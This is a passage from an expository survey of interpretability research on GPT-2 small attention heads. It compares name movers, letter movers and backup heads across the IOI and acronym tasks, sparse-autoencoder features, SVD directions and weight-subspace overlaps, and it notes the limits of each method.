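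The paper calls these heads movers here too, although they do not copy the word "France". One explanation is that the early MLPs add information about the capital at the position of "France", and the head then passes on that information. Path patching supports this, since the heads' outputs depended mainly on the early MLPs at that position. On this view, head 19.15 does the same thing in all three tasks, and only the content of the residual stream differs. The head has one role if we define that role as passing on what the source vector holds, but two if we count copying the source token as a separate role.

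GPT-2 small uses very different components for other tasks. To continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to choose a year after 1732, and it does this mostly with its MLPs. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for this task also belong to the IOI circuit, and all three are induction heads.

In larger GPT-2 models, the overlap between IOI and the colour task is smaller. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of GPT-2 XL's top IOI heads still acted as movers in the colour task, but they mattered less there. A larger model may have more heads that can copy, so each task can rely on different ones.

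### Letter movers in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small's name movers can be compared with the heads it uses to complete acronyms. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave the model 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which it should continue with "WVZ". They used unusual phrases so that the model could not have memorized the acronyms. Each word is two tokens, a capital letter preceded by a space and the rest of the word.

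The researchers changed the word whose letter the model had to predict and patched in the output of one head at a time. Heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 mattered for all three letters. They attend to the capital letter and raise its logit, so the researchers call them letter mover heads. After replacing every head's output with an average, the researchers restored head 8.11 alone, which raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2.

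Both tasks involve copying, but the groups of heads that do it only partly overlap. Head 9.9 is a name mover in the IOI task and a letter mover in the other. Head 10.10, also a letter mover, is a backup name mover in the IOI task. The other two letter movers are not in the IOI circuit, and name movers 9.6 and 10.0 are not among the main letter movers.

The copy is also slightly inexact, because the head reads " W" with a space and promotes "W" without one. GPT-2 treats the two as separate tokens, so testing only whether a token promotes itself could miss this behavior.

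When García-Carrasco and colleagues examined the OV matrix of head 8.11 alone, they saw only a faint tendency for each letter to promote its counterpart. The pattern became clear when they added the matrices of all four heads. The weights are therefore better evidence that the group copies letters than that each head does so reliably. In a separate measurement, head 8.11's output pointed more strongly towards the right letter when the head attended to that letter more, which supports the view that this head copies letters.

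The heads also select a letter differently than in IOI. To predict the first letter, they need to find the first word. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. Earlier heads' attention to the start token generally falls with distance, so it can also serve as a rough indicator of position. When the researchers also swapped how much attention certain earlier heads paid to the start token from those two capitals, the average prediction for the first letter changed to the third word's capital.

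In this task, two of the letter movers, heads 8.11 and 10.10, also bring forward information about the previous word, which helps the model track its position. A mover head may therefore do more than supply the next token, even within a single task.

### Describing a head with a sparse autoencoder

A task shows only what a head does on prompts a researcher has chosen. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) instead studied every head in GPT-2 small on ordinary text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a single meaning.

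In this case, the vector z joins the weighted sums r_i of all 12 heads in a layer, before W_O, and has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The autoencoder approximates it as

z ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is its strength on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. In layer 9, which contains heads 9.6 and 9.9, about 21 features are active at a time.

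Each direction also has 768 numbers, 64 for each head, so one can estimate which heads write a feature by comparing the lengths of these parts. If the part for head 9.9 has length 0.8, the part for 9.6 has length 0.6, and the others are zero, then head 9.9's share is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%.

Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the largest share for each head. They describe head 9.9 as copying, usually names, with some induction. Since induction also involves copying, this description fits a single general role fairly well. They also found late-layer features that each raise the logit of one name after it has appeared in the text. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 contributed the most to these features.

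Most other heads looked less uniform. All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. Another 8 had one or two exceptions, 4 had features of exactly two kinds, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. The researchers conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two things.

That percentage depends on how broadly one defines a role. For instance, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and promote related words. The annotator counted the head as mixed because some of the topics were unrelated, but one could also call it a general topic head. A head that copies both names and letters could likewise be counted as having one role or two.

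### Backup name movers on ordinary text

Head 10.2 provides clearer evidence of separate roles. In the IOI task it is a backup name mover. Its features suggested that it also copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address. Kissane and colleagues tested both uses without the autoencoder by removing the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In each task, removing 10.2 worsened the predictions most.

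Copying a digit and copying a name are versions of the same operation. Head 10.2 also completes web addresses with plausible characters that need not have occurred earlier, so it has at least one role that the label "mover head" does not cover.

The table compares the roles of several heads in the two tasks with their most prominent features on ordinary text.

| Head | In the IOI task | In the acronym task | Main features on ordinary text |
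|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | Letter mover | Copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Letter mover | Completing capital letters, with some tracking of context |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Not in the circuit | Include copying digits and completing web addresses |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Not in the circuit | Official titles |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Not in the circuit | Physical and spatial descriptions |
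| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Not in the circuit | Specific concepts, such as what happens to time |

The description of head 10.10 matches the acronym result, although the two groups of researchers used different methods. Nobody would guess from the features of the last three heads that those heads can copy names. A backup name mover's role in IOI may be a minor part of what it does.

Ten features are a small sample, and a head with several roles could look uniform if one role dominated those ten. The autoencoders are also unreliable on the IOI prompts, where the name movers were first identified. The model's predictions on these prompts changed noticeably when Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 7 to 11 with the autoencoders' approximations. They suggest this is because features for individual names are too rare for the autoencoders to learn well. The description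 of head 9.9 therefore applies to its general behaviour and cannot replace the causal tests on IOI.

### Directions inside head 9.6

Another way to look for separate roles is to divide a head's own matrices. In November 2025, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied singular value decomposition to every head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They then gave each component of each matrix a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusted these values to minimize

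KL divergence from the original model + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term keeps the predictions close to the original, and the second favours switching components off. When a component in the OV or MLP matrices is switched off, it receives activations from an altered prompt instead, so the method keeps only components whose task-specific input matters.

On IOI prompts, a reduced model with fewer than 9% of the components had a KL divergence of 0.21. Its accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. The two models had an exact-match score of 0.77, so the retained components reproduce much, but not all, of the full model's behaviour.

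Ahmad and colleagues then described three of the directions they found in head 9.6:

- Direction 1 has values 20 to 25 times as large for the first token as for any other.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions, with average values of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave".
- Direction 28 responds to names, and often more strongly to the first mention. "Kevin" had a value of 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 at its second.

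They regard these as independent functions within one head. But all three could serve a single job. To copy a name, a head has to distinguish names from other words, and a direction for the first token could support the usual attention sink. The results show that the head's work has parts, but they don't show that those parts are unrelated roles.

The paper also doesn't establish what each direction contributes to the answer. A direction can respond strongly to names without being the reason the head attends to "Mary". Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest activation patching as a next step.

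### Two kinds of broad behaviour in a newer model

The difference between several roles and one broad role is easier to see in two heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work at Anthropic had linked each head to a narrow task, and Luger and colleagues then studied both heads on a wide range of text.

In the earlier work, one of these heads helped the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On other text, it also attends between the parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

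The other head had seemed to select the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. In the examples the researchers examined, it always copied content from the token it attended to, and the model had marked each of these tokens as relevant. The token could be the right answer to a question, the label for a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, and the researchers' best guess is that the head has a single role.

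This head is the closest parallel to a name mover. Its OV matrix does one thing, while its QK matrix picks out the source in many different situations. The evidence on head 9.9 also fits this description. But Luger and colleagues looked at only a few examples in detail, and they say they lack a description precise enough to test on every text.

A third head shows that a narrow test can mislead. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Yet in many examples from ordinary text, the head's attention does not clearly fit this rule. The test captured only part of what the head does, and a high success rate on IOI prompts could likewise reflect only part of a head's behavior.

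A role might also be spread across several heads, so that none of them makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The letter movers would not qualify, because each one visibly attends to the letter the model needs, even though their copying is clearest in the sum of their weights.

### Grouping heads by their weights

If the classes in the IOI circuit reflect general roles, they might be visible in the weights without any prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, first released in January 2026, tests this. Each of a head's four matrices reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream, called a subspace. The paper measures how far two subspaces overlap with

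PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64

where the θs are the angles between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces. In a smaller example, suppose two planes share one line and are otherwise at an angle of 60 degrees. Their overlap is cos² 0° + cos² 60° = 1.25, out of a possible 2. In GPT-2 small the maximum is 64, and two random subspaces would overlap by about 64² / 768 = 5.3.

Unlike the composition score, this measure ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. Some of the largest overlaps match connections that path patching had found. For example, S-inhibition head 8.10 writes to a part of the residual stream that overlaps strongly with the part name mover 9.6 reads to form its queries. This overlap exists regardless of the input text, which supports the idea that the two heads have a lasting connection.

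The paper then ranks pairs of heads by overlap and checks how often the top pairs contain heads from the IOI classes. It counts 36 of the 144 heads as members, including some previous token and induction heads that the researchers added using separate tests. It measures average precision, the share of selected heads that are members, averaged over different list lengths. Average precision was 0.395 for the overlap measure and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25.

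Finding members of the same class is harder. A random pair of heads from the same class had a larger overlap than a random other pair about 81% of the time. But same-class pairs are rare, with only 15 pairs of induction heads among the 10,296 pairs, and the average precision was just 0.047. The weights contain some information about the classes, but someone without the labels could not recover them from this ranking.

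The test also assumes that each head belongs to one class. In the paper, head 10.7 is labeled a negative name mover but also has a high induction score. Many of the words most closely aligned with head 10.6's output subspace concern politics. They resemble the "official titles" that Kissane and colleagues found among the head's features, although the new paper could not confirm that the head makes political words more likely.

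### Changing the IOI prompt

A small change to an IOI prompt can alter what the name movers do. For instance, the model makes errors much more often when an extra sentence mentions Mary again. Conflicting signals about which name to avoid would explain this, even if the name movers kept copying. The error rate alone cannot confirm that explanation, because it does not show where the heads attended.

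Kissane and colleagues studied the position signal more directly. Their layer 5 autoencoder, which works well on IOI prompts, contained three features that clearly affected the answer. All three respond to a repeated word, depending on whether its earlier mention came before or after "and". In the Mary and John sentence, the active feature would be the one for a repeated word that followed "and" in its earlier mention.

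To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. They measured the result on a scale where 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the difference with these outputs set to zero. One set of prompts had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With outputs from these prompts, the logit difference was 93% on this scale.

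This counts against the idea that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions, because the extra text changed that distance. The signal also depends on more than which name came first. When the only change to the prompts was replacing "and" with another word, the names stayed in the same order, but the model retained only 44% with "alongside". Other replacements ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus".

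The effect on the name movers depends on the order of the names. Kissane and colleagues traced the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of head 9.9. If the subject comes second, as in the Mary and John sentence, the signal lowers 9.9's attention to the name after "and" ("John"). If the subject comes first, the name after "and" is the right answer, and the signal raises attention to it. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts. Head 8.6 therefore doesn't always inhibit, so "S-inhibition" also describes only some of the head's behaviour.

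These experiments changed the signals that direct the name movers but not the movers' OV matrices. If a name mover fails on a new prompt, forcing it to attend to the correct name, as Elhelo and Geva did with other heads, would show whether the problem is its attention or its copying.
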